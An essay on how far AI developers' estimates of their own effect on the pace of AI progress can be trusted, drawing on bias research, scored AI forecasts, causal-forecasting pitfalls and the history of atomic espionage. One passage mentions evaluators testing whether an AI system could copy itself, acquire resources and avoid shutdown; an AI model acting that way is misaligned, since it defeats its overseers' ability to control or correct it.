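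When judging developers' estimates, it matters more whether the excuse changes what people believe about others, and the evidence on this is also mixed. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked more than 2,000 Germans to choose between products such as a cheap flight and a more expensive train ticket with lower emissions. Some read a sentence pointing out that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. According to preliminary results, these people made more selfish choices and also thought more of the other participants would choose selfishly. In a 2015 experiment by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues, people who could take more of a partner's earnings were more likely to believe the partner was acting unfairly. Falk and colleagues found no such distortion, perhaps because their participants had simple rules and a definite number to estimate. A question such as whether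 Google would have released a chatbot in 2023 leaves much more room for convenient beliefs.

In the American opioid trade, both companies' denials of responsibility and the measured effects of their actions are unusually well documented. Ziegler and colleagues quote a spokeswoman for McKesson, for years the country's largest distributor of opioids, who said that anyone suggesting the company had influenced the volume consumed misunderstood its role. They contrast this with research showing that Purdue Pharma's marketing of the painkiller OxyContin increased both sales and overdose deaths. The research shows that one company can have a large effect even when many others are ready to sell, but it does not prove McKesson wrong, since delivering a drug is different from promoting it.

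### Claiming too much, including the blame

Influences other than self-interest also affect how people judge their own responsibility. In 1979, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples to estimate separately how much of various household activities each of them was responsible for. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* mentions making breakfast, cleaning the house, shopping for groceries and caring for children. For 16 of 20 activities, the shares the spouses claimed for themselves added up to more than the whole. This was also true of bad things, such as causing arguments, for which self-interest alone would lead people to deny responsibility.

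Ross and Sicoly's main explanation was that people remember their own contributions more easily than their partner's, partly because they were present for all of their own. An engineer at OpenAI similarly remembers months of work on a model and knows little about the months somebody at Google spent on another. The effect may be strong in a field with many companies, since Juliana Schroeder and colleagues found in 2016 that people in larger groups overclaim more.

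This evidence suggests that developers would overestimate their share of responsibility for the AI boom even when they regret it. Musk's statement that founding OpenAI had accelerated the race would then be less convincing as an admission, because someone who remembers his own part vividly may overestimate it without wanting to boast. The same could be true of Zarkesh's letter.

People can overclaim and also use the replacement excuse, because a share of the work is a different quantity from a counterfactual effect. A husband can truthfully say that he makes 70 percent of the breakfasts and that his wife would make them if he stopped. An AI company can believe that it did a third of the important research and that the field would be only a month behind without it. Anyone assessing a developer's claim to a large role therefore needs to know whether it refers to the developer's share of the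 work or to how far behind the field would be without that developer.

Outsiders may also overestimate how self-serving insiders' judgments are. In 1999 Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found that spouses overclaimed responsibility for bad things as well as good ones, but each expected the other to take the credit and avoid the blame. Critics who assume that every insider is minimising the harm may be making the same mistake.

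### When the speaker admits to a stake

Karnofsky told listeners about his family's large stake in Anthropic. That seems honest, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse. Their participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, and estimated its value with a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

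Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when their interest was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or may have wanted to make up for the discount they expected. Participants who knew of the interest discounted the advice, but by too little. Their estimates were less accurate than those of participants who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

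Karnofsky is not much like these advisers, who had no reputation to protect and were paid to mislead strangers, so the lesson is more relevant to his audience. A listener who knows that an estimate may be biased still does not know by how much, and can easily feel that hearing about the stake has dealt with the problem.

Later experiments found more varied effects of disclosure. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that disclosure improved advice when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, because many then avoided one. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, letters telling nearly 2,000 patients about their doctors'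 industry payments made the patients better informed but did not change their trust in the doctors.

Disclosure works best when it discourages people from acquiring a stake, and is much less useful once they have one. An AI company that wanted a believable estimate of its effect on AI progress would do better to ask people who own none of its shares and have no prospect of a job there than to publish its own authors' shareholdings.

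### Why a stake does not settle the matter

A developer's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to look for other evidence. If independent evidence supports the claim, the interest hardly matters. It should also matter little when the developer offers something that others can check, such as a dated launch plan or a rival's job advertisements. It should matter much more when the developer offers only a number, or picks a few documents from an archive that nobody else can see.

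Insiders also know things that outsiders can only guess at, but they know much more about their own company than about its rivals. It would therefore be reasonable to trust them a lot about when their product was ready, but not much about how soon someone else would have matched it.

The alternative judges have motives too. A rival gains if regulators think that a competitor started the race. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and people who approved such a grant would naturally prefer to think that it made AI safer without making it come sooner. Funders of AI's critics would likewise prefer to think that the companies are doing great harm. Even critics with no money at stake can be as partisan as Spamann's students.

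Some large errors have nothing to do with motives. The programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own work, although they had little reason to want a particular answer. Relying only on disinterested observers would not prevent errors of this kind.

The developers are more confident that they influence rivals' safety than that they influence rivals' speed. This difference is a better sign of bias than their stake in the answer, because it can be examined without guessing at anyone's motives, but it could reflect a real difference in their influence.

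### How much to discount

A stake of unknown direction should make a reader less certain of an estimate without moving it up or down. Suppose a reader wants to combine an insider's estimate with an outsider's, and their errors are unrelated. If each estimate gets a weight that reflects its precision, the insider's share of the total is:

weight on insider = outsider's variance ÷ (outsider's variance + insider's ordinary variance + variance due to the stake)

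Suppose the outsider's estimate is typically off by six weeks and the insider's, without a stake, by two. The insider's estimate would then deserve 90 percent of the weight (36 ÷ 40). If a stake typically shifts it by three weeks, in a direction the reader can't tell, it still deserves 73 percent (36 ÷ 49). The two estimates deserve roughly equal weight when the typical shift is about six weeks, and the insider's weight falls to 26 percent at ten weeks. A stake is rarely a reason to ignore someone who knows much more, but it can easily outweigh a small advantage in knowledge.

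If the direction of the bias is clear, the reader should also correct the estimate. The accident experiment gives some idea of how large the correction might be. If both sides were biased equally, each was off by about $10,900, or a little over a third of the judge's award. A developer who understated a true effect by a third would report three weeks when the true answer was four and a half. Bias of that size could not explain why some people say weeks and others say years. But the participants had a complete case file and knew that the award had to be between zero and $100,000. People judging AI acceleration have no such limits, so their bias could be much larger.

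The direction of the bias is clearest when a developer is speaking only to critics or only to investors. In an essay or interview that both groups will read, the developer's two interests push the estimate in opposite directions, and overclaiming may also affect it. Adjusting the estimate either way would then be a guess.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences can show how much its estimates vary. Suppose it tells investors that its nearest rival is a year behind, and in the same month tells regulators that the same rival would have released the same model within four weeks. At least one statement must be badly wrong. But as Spamann points out about his students, a gap between two predictions does not show which one is biased. The truth could be close to either figure, or the company could be exaggerating to both audiences.

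## What forecasters' scored records show about the baseline

Anyone who says that a decision sped up AI has to assume how fast AI would have progressed without it. Forecasts made before the decision are among the few written records of that assumption, and researchers have now scored many AI forecasts against what happened. If such forecasts usually expect progress too late, people who rely on them will credit the decision with progress that was coming anyway.

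### Forecasts from the months before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the participants could not have known about the release.

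By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the forecasters' scores. Four of the questions were about what AI would be able to do. Three concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

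| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability isn't necessarily a mistake just because the outcome happened. The superforecasters' probabilities for the four outcomes multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four happening only if they were independent. The same larger models and better training methods improved all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

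The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 a kilogram (superforecasters) and $3.50 (experts), but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Forecasters therefore do not consistently underestimate technological progress. Any correction for AI has to come from forecasts about AI, and there are not many. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

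Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, members of neither group beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules had an advantage, since many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. But Tetlock had found something similar in 2005. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on world affairs, who had difficulty outperforming even simple statistical models. He also found self-serving biases in how they reasoned about counterfactuals.

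The trend before a decision is therefore a reasonable baseline, and anyone who rejects it should have a reason. But the trend before November 2022 already includes the effects of GPT-3 and OpenAI's other work, so it can serve as a baseline for releasing ChatGPT but not for founding OpenAI. A release may also have mattered even if progress stayed on trend afterward, because progress might otherwise have slowed.

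### Who has been too slow since 2025

Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

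Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, however, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario.

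The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that leading forecasters, both human and AI, still put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at only 5 percent that summer.

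The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since 2025, has also underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so AI had made most of the forecast gain less than three weeks after the survey opened.

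In 2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years before the experts do. In 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts, so it would be risky to assume that the same group's forecasts always need the larger correction.

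Other evidence is more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were 12.6 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable public predictions about that year had mostly been too optimistic, but cautioned that people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make such predictions.

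How far ahead people forecast seems to explain some of this. Forecasts for the end of the same year were mostly close, while the worst misses were for dates years or decades away. Todd also wrote during a burst of progress and chose which forecasts to score. He says most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now. He explains his own early misses by saying that AI had started improving faster in 2024 and he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

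These errors could explain some of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders even if self-interest biased no one. A company leader who expects AI advances to come quickly will expect rivals to make them quickly too, and will conclude that the company made little difference. Someone with a superforecaster's slower baseline will conclude from the same events that the company made a large difference.

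### Eight years early, with two left to explain

Suppose that in 2025 forecasters expect a milestone in 2040, a laboratory releases a hugely popular product in 2027, and the milestone arrives in 2032. The release did not necessarily bring the milestone forward by eight years, because the 2040 forecast might have been wrong even if the product had never been released.

Now suppose that somebody looks up older forecasts of the same kind, from similar people looking about as far ahead, and finds that the milestones came six years before the forecast date on average, although nobody had released anything comparable in the meantime. The forecast of 2040 should then have been 2034:

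years left to explain = forecast date − actual date − usual error = 2040 − 2032 − 6 = 2

Together, the release and everything else forecasters did not foresee, such as cheaper chips or a discovery at a rival laboratory, explain at most two of the eight years.

The two-year limit is only as reliable as the six-year figure for the usual forecasting error. If the errors in the older forecasts ranged from two to ten years, the remainder could be anything from six years to minus two, and the release may have had no effect. The older forecasts also need to come from periods without similar decisions. If laboratories kept surprising forecasters with new products, the usual six-year error already includes the effects of those products, and subtracting it removes part of the effect being measured.

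A third problem is that two years may be too low an estimate, because the forecasters of 2025 may have thought it quite likely that somebody would release such a product. If they gave this a 50 percent chance and believed it would bring the milestone forward by four years, their average forecast was already two years earlier than if they had ruled out a release. Comparing that forecast with the actual date would miss half of the effect.

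The tournament's participants made their predictions before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI then did far better than they had expected. Blaming their error on the release would be this kind of false attribution, because forecasters also underestimated progress that came before it and were still too slow long afterwards. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI's results in June 2022. The median forecast for MATH was 12.7 percent, but a Google model scored 50.3 percent, five months before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers who said 2054 in December 2024 had known about ChatGPT for two years, so their error cannot have come from failing to foresee its release.

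These records don't rule out that ChatGPT had an effect, even a considerable one. Errors in forecasts made several years ahead run to years, so such records can't be used to distinguish between the estimates Christiano and his critic were debating, which ranged from one to sixteen weeks. They could do more to weaken claims that a release brought AGI forward by many years, if the main evidence for those claims is that AI has progressed faster than people expected.

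### The right pace for the wrong reason

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both predicted in 2022 exactly how fast language models would improve. Ana thinks the improvement came from cheaper and more plentiful chips, and that models would be just as good today if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Ben thinks it came from the race that ChatGPT set off, and that models would be two years behind without ChatGPT. They get the same score because they made the same prediction, but at least one of them is badly wrong about the baseline.

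Their scores would differ on other questions. Ana should expect progress to slow when chips run short, even if the companies compete just as hard, while Ben should expect it to slow when a strong competitor drops out. Few forecasters have a good record on questions like these, though it would be much better evidence that they understand the causes of progress than a good record of predicting benchmark scores.

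The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use accuracy on the tournament's early questions to decide whose views about long-term dangers deserved more trust. The correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero, so the forecasters' accuracy does not favour either side. It is still unknown whether accurate forecasters are better at long-term questions, because nobody knows the answers yet.

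Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, discusses Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which became famous for its accuracy. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that reason in writing before they answer, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He did much worse on politics and culture, where he expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems. *AI 2027* has also done well on technology so far, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo argues that these forecasters succeeded on technology largely by extrapolating straight lines on graphs, which does not help with political change.

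This evidence comes only from one forecaster's work and a scenario he wrote with others. But the baseline for ChatGPT depends heavily on when Google's managers would have approved a chatbot and how investors would have behaved in the meantime. Predicting those things is more like predicting China's industrial policy than predicting a benchmark score.

In its programme description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA noted that hardly any research had measured how accurate counterfactual forecasts are. Experience may not make up for this lack of evidence, because IARPA also reports that best practices derived from experience are generally ineffective.

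### "If" is not "because"

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have often ignored forecasts, partly because a forecast of what will happen does not show what their choices would change. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the date of AGI differs under different investment policies. A conditional forecast is a forecast of one event assuming that another happens, and it may still not describe what the assumed event would cause.

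The two events may share a cause, as when a war both slows AI and leads to more deaths from disease. In Alexander's example, a bad economy in 2026 helps the Democrats win that year's election and lasts into 2027, so their victory predicts the bad economy that follows without causing it.

The same thing can happen with an AI release. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that researchers will discover a much cheaper way to train models. If they do, a laboratory called Cedar has an 80 percent chance of releasing a new assistant, and AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2035. If they don't, both chances are 20 percent. Cedar's release has no effect on AGI in either case. A perfectly accurate forecaster will nevertheless say:

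chance of AGI by 2035 if Cedar releases = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

chance of AGI by 2035 if Cedar does not = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

Someone who reads the gap of 24 percentage points as Cedar's effect mistakenly attributes the effect of cheap training to the release. A perfect record on conditional questions would not prevent this mistake, because both conditional forecasts are correct and the error lies in how the gap between them is interpreted.

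One repair is to put the shared cause into the question. If training becomes cheap, the chance of AGI is 60 percent with or without the release, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20 percent either way, so the forecaster can see that the release makes no difference. In general:

effect of the release = sum over all circumstances of (chance of the circumstance × difference the release makes in it)

Ten circumstances that may or may not hold make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to work through. Alexander reports that staff at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI forecasters could do it at modest cost. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on choosing the right circumstances. If the list leaves out an important shared cause, some of the false effect remains. If it includes a consequence of the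 release, such as how much investors spend afterwards, the forecaster will hold that fixed and miss the main way a release could speed up AI.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* instead proposes limiting the question to decisions that one person will make soon, that are hard to reverse, and whose full context the forecaster knows. Its example is a policymaker deciding whether to support a legislative pause on training the most advanced models. The last condition matters because if the forecaster already knows everything the policymaker knows, the decision reveals nothing new about the world, so any difference between the forecasts for each choice should come from the decision's consequences. FutureSearch describes its forecaster as empirically validated, but it sells AI forecasts. Its conditions also fit a laboratory's next launch much better than the founding of OpenAI, which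 involved several people with different motives and happened more than ten years ago.

If Cedar flipped a coin to choose between launching in May and November, cheap training could not influence the choice, so a conditional forecast for each month would also be a causal one. Economists have suggested random decisions like this for prediction markets. Few companies would decide an important launch this way, though an undecided company would lose little by doing so.

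Simulated worlds may at least show how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. Alexander expects the institute's work with Freeciv to help, because researchers can ask all three kinds of question about the same game. AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year ago, the institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that AI did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

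### Debates between opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree in advance on which results would count for each side. Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to exchanging angry papers. It might seem ideal for a question like OpenAI's effect on the pace of AI progress, where each side can explain away almost any evidence afterwards.

The record on AI so far is discouraging. Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments, though the tournament was not a full adversarial collaboration. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI in the long run, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

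In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a stricter version with 22 people. Half of them were worried about AI and put the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The other half, mostly superforecasters, said 0.12 percent. Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

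The exercise did more to show where the two groups disagreed. When they considered the next thousand years instead, they gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, that AI would severely harm humanity. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how fast things would happen rather than whether AI is dangerous. People who disagree about speed will also start from different baselines when they judge a company's effect.

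Nobody appears to have held an adversarial collaboration about how much a company sped up AI. Such a collaboration could be quite small. Christiano and his critic might each write down what they would conclude if Google's internal plans from autumn 2022 included a chatbot launch by the following summer, and what they would conclude if they did not. The midpoints of their current estimates are about two and a half weeks for Christiano and twelve for his critic. If the critic would come down to five weeks on seeing such a plan, and Christiano would go up to eight on learning that there was none, either finding would remove more than half of the gap. If neither would move, their disagreement is not really about Google, and they could turn to how much extra money speeds up research.

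## Insider claims about the atomic bomb, checked against archives

Google's plans from 2022 are still private, but historians have records of two older projects in which insiders made similar judgments. Soviet physicists and spies judged how much espionage had sped up their country's atomic bomb, and German physicists explained why Germany had never built one. Historians could later partly check both against documents and secret recordings from the time.

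### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Spies had helped the Soviet program. In 1941 one gave Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was possible, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

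Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, thought the stolen plans had brought the test forward by two or three years, as Higgins reported in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. The historian David Holloway, who interviewed many of the scientists, believed the plans had saved months or even years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on his book, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the plans, which implies a saving of 16 to 40 months. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates of about two years. These figures are close together, but they may not be independent, since Holloway interviewed Khariton.

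Khariton conceded that spying saved two or three years, a higher estimate than his interests would suggest. He was angry that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had begun claiming much of the credit for the bomb in the late 1980s, and *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible.

Vladimir Barkovsky, who gathered technical secrets in London during the war, had the opposite interest. *Trinity at Dubna*, by Reed and Kramish, describes a 1996 reunion he attended. He agreed there that intelligence had saved time, but said the Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems and denied that espionage had played the most important role.

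Neither concession went against the speaker's interests as much as it seems to. Barkovsky was speaking to an audience of the people who had built the bomb. Khariton had supported copying the American design when the physicist Peter Kapitsa was urging Stalin to let Soviet scientists develop their own, and a large saving makes Khariton's choice look wise. Crediting spies with helping on the atomic bomb may also have made him more believable when he denied that they had helped with the hydrogen bomb.

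The two men were also arguing mostly about credit rather than time saved. Khariton could believe, without contradiction, that Soviet physicists had done nearly all the work and that they would have needed two more years without the plans. He said they had repeated all the American calculations in case the plans were a trick.

Other intelligence veterans made claims that matched their interests much more closely. The former spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov wrote in a 1994 book that physicists such as Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. Physics Today pointed out that none of the documents in the book's appendices mentioned either man. Sudoplatov also wrote that Soviet spies had learned immediately of Fermi's first working reactor, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, the same appendices show that Soviet experts were still expecting such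 a success six months later. In 1991 a serving KGB officer had claimed that a senior American physicist, code-named Perseus, spied for Moscow. After the American government released decoded Soviet cables in 1995, most historians concluded that the KGB had invented Perseus, basing him partly on a real but much more junior spy.

Documents can expose invented claims like these because names and dates can be checked. They are less useful for estimating how much time the spies saved. Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote during the war that intelligence had let his team bypass many laborious stages of the work. He was the person best placed to know, so this is good evidence that the intelligence helped, but he did not say how many months it saved.

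Many of Kurchatov's colleagues could not have judged how much time the spying saved, because he was not allowed to tell them about it. Instead, he presented stolen ideas as his own suggestions and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway describes how awkward it was when his colleagues learned decades later where the ideas had come from. A physicist who said in 1980 that the Soviet Union had needed no help might therefore have been sincere.

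### A copied bomb and a Soviet one

The Soviet test record offers a partial check on Khariton's estimate. The first bomb copied the American design because Stalin wanted one quickly and the Americans had already shown that theirs worked. On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which was smaller and about twice as powerful. This was almost 25 months after the first test, within Khariton's range of two to three years.

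That gap is a good measure of the time saved only if the Soviet design would have been ready in September 1951 without the copy. It might have been ready sooner, because Khariton's team was already working on its own design in 1945 and then had to concentrate on the copy. It might have been ready later, because the team learned from building the copy and from other intelligence. For example, Fuchs had warned that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which made a simpler kind of bomb impractical. This was new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test.

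A design was also useless without plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. In 1945 the Soviet Union had only about five tonnes of uranium and few known deposits. Khariton helped find a large hidden stock in Germany, which Kurchatov said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The reactor that made plutonium for the bomb started in June 1948. Reed and Kramish report that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for one bomb by the end of June 1949, that deliveries continued until August, and that assembly tests began 11 days before the explosion.

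If other preparations are left aside, the date therefore depended on whichever came later:

date of first bomb = later of (date the design is ready, date the plutonium is ready)

If spying had no effect on the supply of plutonium, the American plans saved no time if the Soviet design would have been ready by the summer of 1949, and about a year if it would have taken until the summer of 1950. The 1951 test of the Soviet design cannot show which date is right, because a shortage of plutonium may have delayed that test too. Khariton suggested that plutonium was so scarce that the Soviet Union had no bombs between the 1949 and 1951 tests.

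Spying probably affected the Soviet supply of plutonium. In 1943 Soviet intelligence obtained detailed information about the metal, which soon became the preferred material for the first bombs. Practical skills were much harder to steal. Soviet chemists expected their process to purify plutonium by a factor of a million, but it achieved only 860, and they had to develop a new one from scratch. The Soviet Union tested a bomb 32 months after its first chain reaction, compared with 31 months for the United States. The stolen plans may have saved little time at that stage, or a country ruined by war may have needed them to keep pace.

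Uranium enrichment gives some independent support for a date of 1951 or 1952. Highly enriched uranium can be used in a simpler bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, and Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have been of this type if the material had been available earlier. So even if the physicists had failed to design a plutonium bomb, they might have tested a uranium one in 1951 or soon afterwards, assuming enrichment would have gone equally well without the spies.

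### Four years early or two years late

American intelligence had expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) found that the CIA still gave these dates in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave mid-1953 again three days before President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had a bomb.

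| Baseline for the first Soviet bomb | Date | Apparent effect of espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Khariton's estimate | August 1951 to August 1952 | 2–3 years saved |
| Best estimate in Carnegie Quarterly | 1951 or 1952 | 16–40 months saved |
| Test of the Soviet design | September 1951 | 25 months saved |
| CIA's most probable date | Mid-1953 | 46 months saved |
| Kurchatov's original target | 1947 | At least 20 months lost |

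Much of the gap between the CIA's date and the actual one came from a mistake about uranium, so using the CIA's date would overstate how much the spies helped. Analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little ore for a large project. In 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month, but the analysts trusted their ore figures instead.

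They also became more confident as their forecasts became less accurate. In October 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953, and over the next two years they moved towards 1953. They considered espionage but thought the shortage of uranium ore cancelled out any advantage from it. Someone who used their forecast as the baseline would therefore credit espionage with time that the Soviet Union saved by finding uranium in other ways.

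Kurchatov's target is an even worse baseline, because his team already had the American plans when he set it. It still shows that insiders can be too optimistic, since he knew far more about the project than the CIA did and his target was about two years too early. Holloway notes that the Soviet test seemed alarmingly early to the Americans but well behind schedule to the Soviet leadership.

### News of a rival

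The answer also depends on whether one imagines history without the spies or without the American bomb. Soviet intelligence had known about the American project for years, but Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that the reports were a trap. In May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb a top priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining and construction. Without the spies, Hiroshima would still have given the Soviet Union a reason to hurry and shown that a bomb could work. The Soviet Union would also have had the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of its project.

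The hydrogen bomb provides something closer to a controlled comparison. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American idea for such a bomb, and the Soviet Union set up two groups to study the problem. Only one received his information, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov was in the other. Sakharov's group concluded that the first group's design would not work, according to The New York Review of Books, and he then proposed the one that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Khariton said that the American information had been wrong. With only two groups to compare, Sakharov's talent may explain the result better than his group's lack of stolen information, but such information evidently did not always save time.

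Public news had a clearer effect. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and Beria did nothing. When Truman announced early in 1950 that the United States would build one, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within weeks. The physicists already had the idea, but the announcement gave their leaders a reason to fund it. The same distinction between having an idea and having a reason to fund it matters in judging how ChatGPT affected Google, which already had strong language models.

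Khariton told Higgins that Soviet physicists had developed the hydrogen bomb entirely on their own. The claim was in his interest, but the records mostly support it. Holloway found no evidence that intelligence had contributed to Sakharov's design. In November 1955, shortly before testing a more powerful type, the project's leaders wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea. They thought it likely only because of the size of the American explosions, which suggests that the Soviets had not stolen the idea.

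### The German physicists at Farm Hall

In July 1945 the Allies brought ten captured German physicists to Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations for six months. Nine had worked on Germany's uranium project, including Werner Heisenberg, its most famous scientist. On 6 August the physicists heard on the radio that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb.

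The German physicists held at Farm Hall were "completely staggered" by the announcement of the atomic bomb and at first thought it was a bluff, according to the British report in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Later that evening they accepted that the news was true and began discussing why Germany had failed.

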